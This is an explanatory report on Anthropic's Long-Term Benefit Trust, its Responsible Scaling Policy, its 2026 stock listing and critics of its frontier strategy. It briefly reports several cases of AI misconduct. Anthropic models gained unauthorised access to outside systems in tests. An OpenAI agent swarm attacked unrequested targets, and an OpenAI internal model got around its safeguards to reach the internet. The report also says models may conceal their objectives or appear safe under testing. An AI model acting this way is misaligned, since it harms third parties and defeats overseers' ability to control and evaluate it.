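# The Long-Term Benefit Trust in Anthropic's mission and strategy

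## Anthropic's mission and its core views on AI safety

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees that elects and removes a majority of the board of directors of Anthropic, an AI company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created the trust to help balance its commercial interests against its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

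Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that includes some of the most capable in existence, which the industry calls frontier models. It has also believed since its founding that such models could be catastrophically dangerous. Its reasons for building them anyway go back to its founders' break with OpenAI, another AI company.

### From OpenAI to the stock market

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by siblings Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. Most early staff came from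 the AI safety research and policy community, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

Anthropic had a safety team before it released a product. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company released Claude publicly once the gap between Claude and the best models on the market had narrowed.

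Anthropic was then a small research organization. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $17.0 billion in revenue, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It employs more than 5,000 people. It had raised $141 billion before selling any shares to the public, by the count of the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026, made them public on October 26 and amended them on November 2.

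Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, and the stock closed its first day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion.

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth roughly $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing, as Rijo reported. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic would still owe those payments if it held back a model on safety grounds.

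### What Anthropic believed in 2023

Anthropic published its core views in March 2023. They rest on three beliefs.

The first is that more computation leads fairly predictably to AI progress. In 2019 several members of the future founding team worked out "scaling laws", regularities that let researchers predict how much a model will improve as they make it larger and train it on more data. The computation going into the largest models had by then been growing about tenfold a year. The team had thought that certain abilities, such as logical reasoning or handling images as well as text, might be obstacles that would slow or stop progress, but by 2023 models had overcome several of them. Training a model also still cost far less than a big science project like the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending could keep growing. Anthropic expected AI to speed up AI research too, and saw early signs of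 this in models that helped programmers. It called this picture more likely than not, but conceded that it might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its judgement.

The second belief is that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to reliably behave well. Anthropic compared the difficulty to chess, where a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. People who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the same position. If such a system pursued goals at odds with human interests, its makers might not notice until it was too late. Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem.

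The third concerns competition. Rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Catastrophe might then come from an AI that strategically pursues dangerous goals, or from one that makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Anthropic expected the technical and competitive dangers to make each other worse, since careful engineering is harder in a disrupted and hurried world.

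Anthropic would have liked AI progress to slow down, ideally so that the transition to advanced AI took centuries, but it wrote that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated instead of the ones it hoped for. It therefore argued that a safety-minded organisation needs its own frontier models to study.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic wrote that the alignment problem could be anywhere from very easy to impossible to solve, and it divided this range into three scenarios.

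In the optimistic scenario, safety methods that existed in 2023 are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own technique, which trains a model on AI feedback guided by written principles. The main dangers would be deliberate misuse, mass automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic accepted that its conduct would matter much less in such a world. Its research would bring useful applications forward, and it might turn towards helping policymakers.

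Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where catastrophe is possible, perhaps plausible, but a large enough scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to other developers. At the harder end of this range, it placed its hopes in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a model's inner workings into something a person can read and check.

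In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" because nobody can control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more capable than people. In that case, nobody should develop or deploy such a system. Anthropic's role would be to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could act. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" variant, in which it might be right to halt AI progress while everyone worked on safety.

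A safeguard against commercial pressure matters mostly in this last case. In an optimistic world, it makes little difference who governs Anthropic. In an intermediate one, the same work often helps both safety and sales, because a more honest and dependable model is also a better product, and Anthropic itself described many of its alignment techniques as economically valuable. In a pessimistic world, safety and sales conflict, because the company would have to make and publish the case against its own future products and give up the work on which its revenue and share price depend.

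The evidence would probably be ambiguous as well. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. A model that passes even the hardest behavioural tests might be safe, or it might have learned to appear safe during them. Anthropic thought that telling these apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability, and very difficult with it. Executives who wanted to launch the model could honestly interpret such results as good news.

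Anthropic's remedy was to act by default as though the pessimistic scenario may still hold unless there is sufficient evidence that it does not. This rule is sensible, but the 2023 document doesn't specify who decides what evidence is sufficient. It is also vague about who would halt development, and mostly describes stopping as something the world would do after being warned. The closest it came to a promise about Anthropic's own conduct was a plan to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if the company could meet safety standards. That plan became the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development and release of more capable models to safety measures.

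### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic's belief in rapid progress has held up, and its leaders now state it with less hedging. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that models that could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier now write most of the code at the big AI companies. The feedback loop that Anthropic anticipated in 2023 has arrived too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because it was increasingly able to help build its own successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, a threshold that triggers extra safety rules.

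Anthropic's fullest recent statement on whether anyone can make powerful AI systems behave as intended is its prospectus, the document in which it described itself to investors. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though it said it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Mills reported that it also conceded that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and implement matching safety measures.

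The presence of these warnings proves little about Anthropic's sincerity, because securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, and lawyers prefer to list too much. Mowshowitz thought the document played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their objectives. In 2023 it had made better measurement one of its two research goals so that it could tell which scenario it was in. If measurement gets worse as models get stronger, the pessimistic scenario will be harder to recognise when recognising it matters most.

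Anthropic's view on slowing down AI development has changed the most. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that spending an extra year or two doing so could greatly reduce the risk. He was persuaded by the acceleration of AI development and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

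So he now wants developers to slow the rate at which capabilities improve, though explicitly not to halt, which he calls pacing the frontier. Anthropic committed on its own to one step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The remaining steps depend on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to confirm that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also saw a tension between the pacing proposal and the company's core business plan, which by his reading is recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals.

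Anthropic's position on the scenarios themselves has shifted more quietly. In 2023 it declined to take a strong stance on which one was real. By November 2026 its chief executive was saying that he believes AI can be built safely, and that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. He called stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable, but added the clearest promise on the subject in a parenthesis: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

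That goes further than the 2023 text, since it mentions Anthropic itself stopping. But it depends on the people who run a very valuable company changing their minds, and Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Readers may reasonably ask how much worse the odds would have to look before Anthropic stopped.

### Boards and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary company, the board of directors has the formal authority to force such a stop. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, such as a merger, and oversees how managers run the business. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who normally have to look after the shareholders' financial interests.

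In the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which ABC News republished, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public square, his offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth that rejecting it would have breached their duties.

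A public benefit corporation loosens that constraint. It is still a for-profit company, but its directors must balance three things. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists them as the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors of such a company could turn down a lucrative deal or delay a profitable model and defend the choice as part of their job. In contrast, the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured when it went public in 2004, was not binding.

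A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight directors should give each one, and benefit to humanity is far harder to measure than profit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, so it is debatable whether that purpose would support giving up development altogether. Other public benefit corporations offer little guidance. The listed ones so far include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are far smaller than Anthropic and have no comparable power to do harm. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if and when the public benefit becomes costly.

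The legal form also doesn't by itself change who picks the directors. Shareholders can ordinarily replace a board they consider too cautious, and Anthropic gave the trust a say over a majority of the seats to guard against that.

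## The case for staying at the frontier and the "race to the top"

A cautious board is only worth having if the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier in the first place. Anthropic's argument that it is rests on four premises:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Researchers need frontier models to learn how to make such AI safe.
3. Only a company with large revenues can keep building frontier models.
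4. A safer developer that succeeds commercially will change how its rivals, its customers and lawmakers behave.

In November 2026, Amodei concluded that a company that operated this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

### Powerful AI is coming anyway

Amodei assumes that many organisations can build powerful AI. In September, he argued that if Anthropic abstained, humanity would lose the technology's benefits or authoritarian powers would end up with it. On this view, Anthropic's withdrawal would remove one of the more careful developers and change little else.

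Critics answer that the prediction is partly self-fulfilling, since every company that joins the race gives the others a reason to hurry. The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that few companies compete at the frontier, so one more serious rival matters. Even a company that cares nothing about human extinction has ordinary reasons to delay a launch, such as bugs and security holes, but it is more likely to cut corners if a rival might launch first. The post estimates that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little", though not by much. Anthropic's founders also helped start the race. The team behind the scaling laws went on to lead the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic called arguably the first modern large language model.

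Powerful AI would very likely arrive without Anthropic, but the company may well affect when. If an extra year or two of research would help as much as Amodei believes, a developer that brings powerful AI forward by even a few months does real harm, and Anthropic has to make up for that harm elsewhere.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic's core views gave four reasons for staying at the frontier. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers can't make much progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because future models worry them most. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments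 on large models are likely to produce evidence that convinces others.

These are good reasons to want access to frontier models but weaker reasons to build models that advance the frontier, and in 2023 Anthropic seemed to agree. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, though it also worried that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. It generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, explaining that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

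Some early backers say Anthropic's leaders told them it would not push the frontier. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and the 2023 text stops short of a promise. But Anthropic fairly clearly pushes the frontier now. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company announced a rule for each of its models that "advances the frontier". Amodei's justification for being in front also differs from the four reasons above. He says the leading company can pull others upward more strongly, though he grants that a company in second place can also pull them upward.

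Anthropic's promise to give evaluators inside access may now offer outside researchers another way to study the strongest models. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If every frontier company did this, researchers could study those models without founding another competitor. Anthropic responded to this kind of suggestion in 2023 by saying that research isn't enough, and that somebody also has to know how to build the findings into real systems quickly.

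### Frontier models need revenue

Anthropic's computing commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. No university or charity could sign contracts this large, and Anthropic can honour them only if its sales keep growing fast.

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software tools for thinking, objected that the 2023 statement hardly discusses incentives. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic described competitive races as a danger to the world but wrote little about how selling models might distort its own judgement. It did say that the tension between caution and staying near the frontier drove its approach to corporate governance, among other things.

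A harsher version of the objection is that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. Each generation of models costs more than the last, so a developer has to keep persuading investors that it will earn more from their money than its rivals would. A developer that gives up revenue for safety can buy less computing power, so it trains weaker models and loses customers. After a few generations of models, the only companies left at the frontier are those that behaved like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders intended.

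Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire and sell, so some of its restraint has probably made up for the losses it caused. The objection concerns restraint that leaves the company worse off even in the long run.

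### How the race to the top should work

The race to the top is supposed to work through imitation. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and publishes the details. Job candidates, customers and journalists begin to favour the company for it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. Once several companies follow it, lawmakers can require the rest to do so, because nobody can still claim it is impossible. Amodei stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

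His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects it can give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think it wants to hear about. His bigger complaint is that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safer conduct and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the trade is a bad one. Amodei concedes part of this, calling it a "real tension" that being ahead also accelerates the field.

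### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether imitation works. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of capability. ASL-3, for instance, guards against people with modest resources and expertise using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

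In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and lead rivals to introduce similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the most expensive safeguards were required.

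Within months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because governments were also pressing for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. Still, Anthropic was first, and the new laws resemble what it had done voluntarily.

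The policy also changed Anthropic's own conduct. To meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. In the same month, however, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

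The other hopes fared worse. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The US government came to prioritise competitiveness over safety. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to put in place. The research organisation RAND had judged that its top security standard, which would stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

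That put Anthropic's original promise in doubt. As PC Gamer quoted it, Anthropic had written that its safety levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, removed that promise and rearranged much of the rest, as Williams and Freund set out:

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
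|---|---|---|
| Holding back | Anthropic implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards stay, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Stronger security at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |
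| Publication | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's reason was competition. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world loses the careful company's safety research and gains nothing.

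The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, included a footnote that widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments.

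Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise a company won't keep. They also accept Anthropic's point that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. But a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not.

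The timing suggests that the incentive problem is more than theoretical. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its newest model did not cross this threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic may have dropped the lower threshold because it was badly designed, because it was about to constrain the company, or both.

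Anthropic has revised the policy three more times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this does not commit it to pausing. Later that month it gave the trust more say over outside reviews, and in May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Imitation seems to work for measures that a company can afford on its own, such as publishing a framework or filtering dangerous requests. Anthropic now says it can't be the first to adopt the most expensive ones. Version 3.0 commits it to try to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable, which fits the race to the top. But companies can also copy weaker policies, and Williams and Freund worry that those which modelled theirs on Anthropic's will now loosen them too.

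### Anthropic's record on regulation

If competition prevents any one company from adopting the most burdensome safeguards alone, the obvious remedy is a law requiring every company to adopt them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for such a law.

Critics say Anthropic has sometimes pushed for weaker safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) charges that Anthropic refused to back California's AI safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions. It also reports that experts criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill in October 2026 for weakening the states' efforts and doing too little about catastrophic risk. The institute campaigns against Anthropic's strategy, and both accounts are its summaries of longer disputes.

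Anthropic's defenders can point to Amodei's public opposition in 2025 to an attempt to bar states from regulating AI without passing a federal law to replace state rules. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the milder measures Anthropic had mostly supported, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. By November he was proposing a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. He wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. They are hard to reconcile with a draft from a month earlier that weakened state laws, unless Anthropic changed its mind or the critics misread the draft.

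Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. To Vima reported that David Sacks, an investor who informally advises President Trump, has accused its leaders of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back their competitors. A company could in principle favour rules that mainly burden others while resisting those that bind itself. Amodei's November proposals would bind Anthropic more tightly than anything it had backed before. They count against that suspicion, but only if the company still supports them when a bill is close to passing.

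### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic conceded that stopping alone would be easier to arrange, but The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company thought this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

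Many Anthropic employees wanted governments to make coordination possible. In July, more than 1,000 people at frontier companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A copy of the signatory list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on July 28 includes 1,134 people, 533 of them from Anthropic.

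Amodei adopted the letter's language in September, and in November Anthropic went further than its June position. It delayed its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports these details and adds that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

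So Anthropic will slow down somewhat on its own. The delay is costly for a company that had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. The 14-day wait is much less impressive, because Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. But a fixed wait ends regardless of what evaluators have found, and two weeks gives them little time to look.

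These steps are also poor evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example. Lotz reported that OpenAI had delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. An alarming incident seems to have prompted that delay, rather than the example of a responsible competitor, as the race to the top would require.

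Meanwhile, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about AI that improves itself while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Amodei's own standard, from September, is that companies must pursue this kind of self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", but a company whose business plan depends on it cannot choose to forgo it.

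### The break with the safety community

By the autumn of 2026, some of Anthropic's former allies no longer accepted its case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September and accused AI firms of rushing recklessly to build self-improving systems that could threaten human survival (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

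In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

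The day before, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for rules that suit it. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so the signatories are unlikely to all want the same thing from the company.

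A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has sought to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remains true to its vision. This reply restates the strategy but doesn't address the charge that success has changed how careful the company is.

Amodei says rivals copy Anthropic's practices largely because those practices attract good people. If researchers who care about safety follow Bengio's advice, Anthropic will lose much of its influence over other companies, as well as the staff who would object to a reckless decision. The July letter had 533 employee signatures, which suggests that many such people were still there that summer.

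## How the trust is meant to make commercial growth defensible

Even someone who accepts the case for staying at the frontier could doubt that a company earning billions from its models will judge their dangers honestly. Anthropic designed the trust to address that doubt and explained its reasoning in 2023.

### The externalities argument

The reasoning starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal between two parties creates for people who never agreed to it. A factory and its customers can both gain from a sale while the people downstream get the pollution. Anthropic also pointed to banks, whose risks can spread through the financial system, and to weapons makers. Some externalities are good, as when one company's investment in research benefits its whole industry.

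Customers, workers and suppliers can partly protect themselves by refusing a deal or asking for better terms. The general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge for the harm it suffers. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than anything before it, from enormous gains in health to fundamental threats to humanity. It also thought that the laws and social norms that restrain other dangerous industries did not yet restrain AI.

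Under ordinary company law, stockholders elect and remove the directors, and only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares. A director who delays a profitable model to protect the public therefore answers to people who lose money from the delay, and may lose money too.

Public benefit status only partly solves this problem. It allows directors to weigh the public interest, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to appoint them, dismiss them or sue them for weighing it badly. Anthropic gave some of that power to trustees with no financial stake in the company, and called the result "a different kind of stockholder". If these trustees elect most of the directors, most of the board has a reason to care what they think.

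The argument is persuasive about directors, who have good reason to listen to whoever can replace them. It is weaker on how the trustees come to represent the public. Anthropic's board chose the first five and sitting trustees choose their successors, so the public can neither choose nor dismiss them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explains that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. It describes no such right for people whom a model might harm.

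The trustees aren't instructed to put safety first, either. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, but this one is a "purpose trust" whose purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must protect the same balance of interests as the directors, so a trustee could in good conscience support releasing a model earlier because it would speed up medical research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which fits its founding documents.

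### What Anthropic claimed for the trust

In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". The documents for Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021, had already provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic spent the time in between looking for weaknesses in the legal structure and choosing trustees.

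According to Morley and colleagues, the trust that replaced the committee would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted the chance to correct mistakes along the way. It also guessed that a young company works best when few people have a say, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

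Anthropic limited the trust's role as well as its early powers. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or in "our ordinary commercial strategy", because it believed that safety and sales usually support each other. The trust was meant for extreme events. For example, it could make sure that executives had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, instead of prioritizing being first to market.

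That boundary is hard to maintain because ordinary commercial decisions determine how much caution will cost the company later. If the trustees treat Anthropic's huge computing contracts as ordinary strategy and leave them to management, they may find that the company can hardly afford to act carefully when the extreme event comes.

Anthropic has not said outright that it may keep building more powerful models because the trust will hold it to its mission, though some people draw that stronger conclusion. In 2023 it predicted "better decision making when the stakes are highest", and Anthropic (2026), announcing in July that the economist Ben Bernanke had joined the trust, called the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its lawyers came closer when they wrote that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together, and that Anthropic therefore wanted a structure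 that would commit it to safety while letting it earn profits for investors.

A critic attributes something like the stronger argument to Anthropic. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complains that Anthropic sometimes calls the trust an experiment but mostly cites it as evidence that the company can put safety and the sharing of benefits ahead of profit. Readers can easily go on to conclude that the trust justifies growth.

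The reasons to build frontier models have to come from the four premises about powerful AI, research, revenue and rivals, because the trust doesn't provide any. At best, the trust removes the objection that money will corrupt the company's judgement. If Anthropic's presence speeds up the race, or if its rivals ignore its example, even excellent trustees won't solve either problem.

### Who elects the directors

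Anthropic's share structure changed when it went public. The offering closed on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and two groups now elect its board.

The trust elects four of the seven directors through a single share of Class T stock, which has no economic value and no expiry date. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has held the right to four seats since February. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share carries no vote on other matters that stockholders decide.

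The founders control the general stockholder vote that fills the other three seats. Their company holds the single share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the votes however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

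This changes what the trust protects against. The 2023 argument was about stockholders who push directors towards profit. As long as the founders agree with each other, outside investors can't elect a single director, so commercial pressure has to reach the board largely through the founders. They have their own reasons to feel it, since each owns about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. For now, the trust mainly checks the founders' judgement, but if their share lapses, it will again check outside investors.

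Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, hold three of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board. The fourth fell vacant when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. It was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, hold the board's other three seats.

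When the trust chooses its "designated" director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and put the question to Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. This check doesn't apply to the trust's other three seats, which are one short of a majority.

### Powers short of a veto

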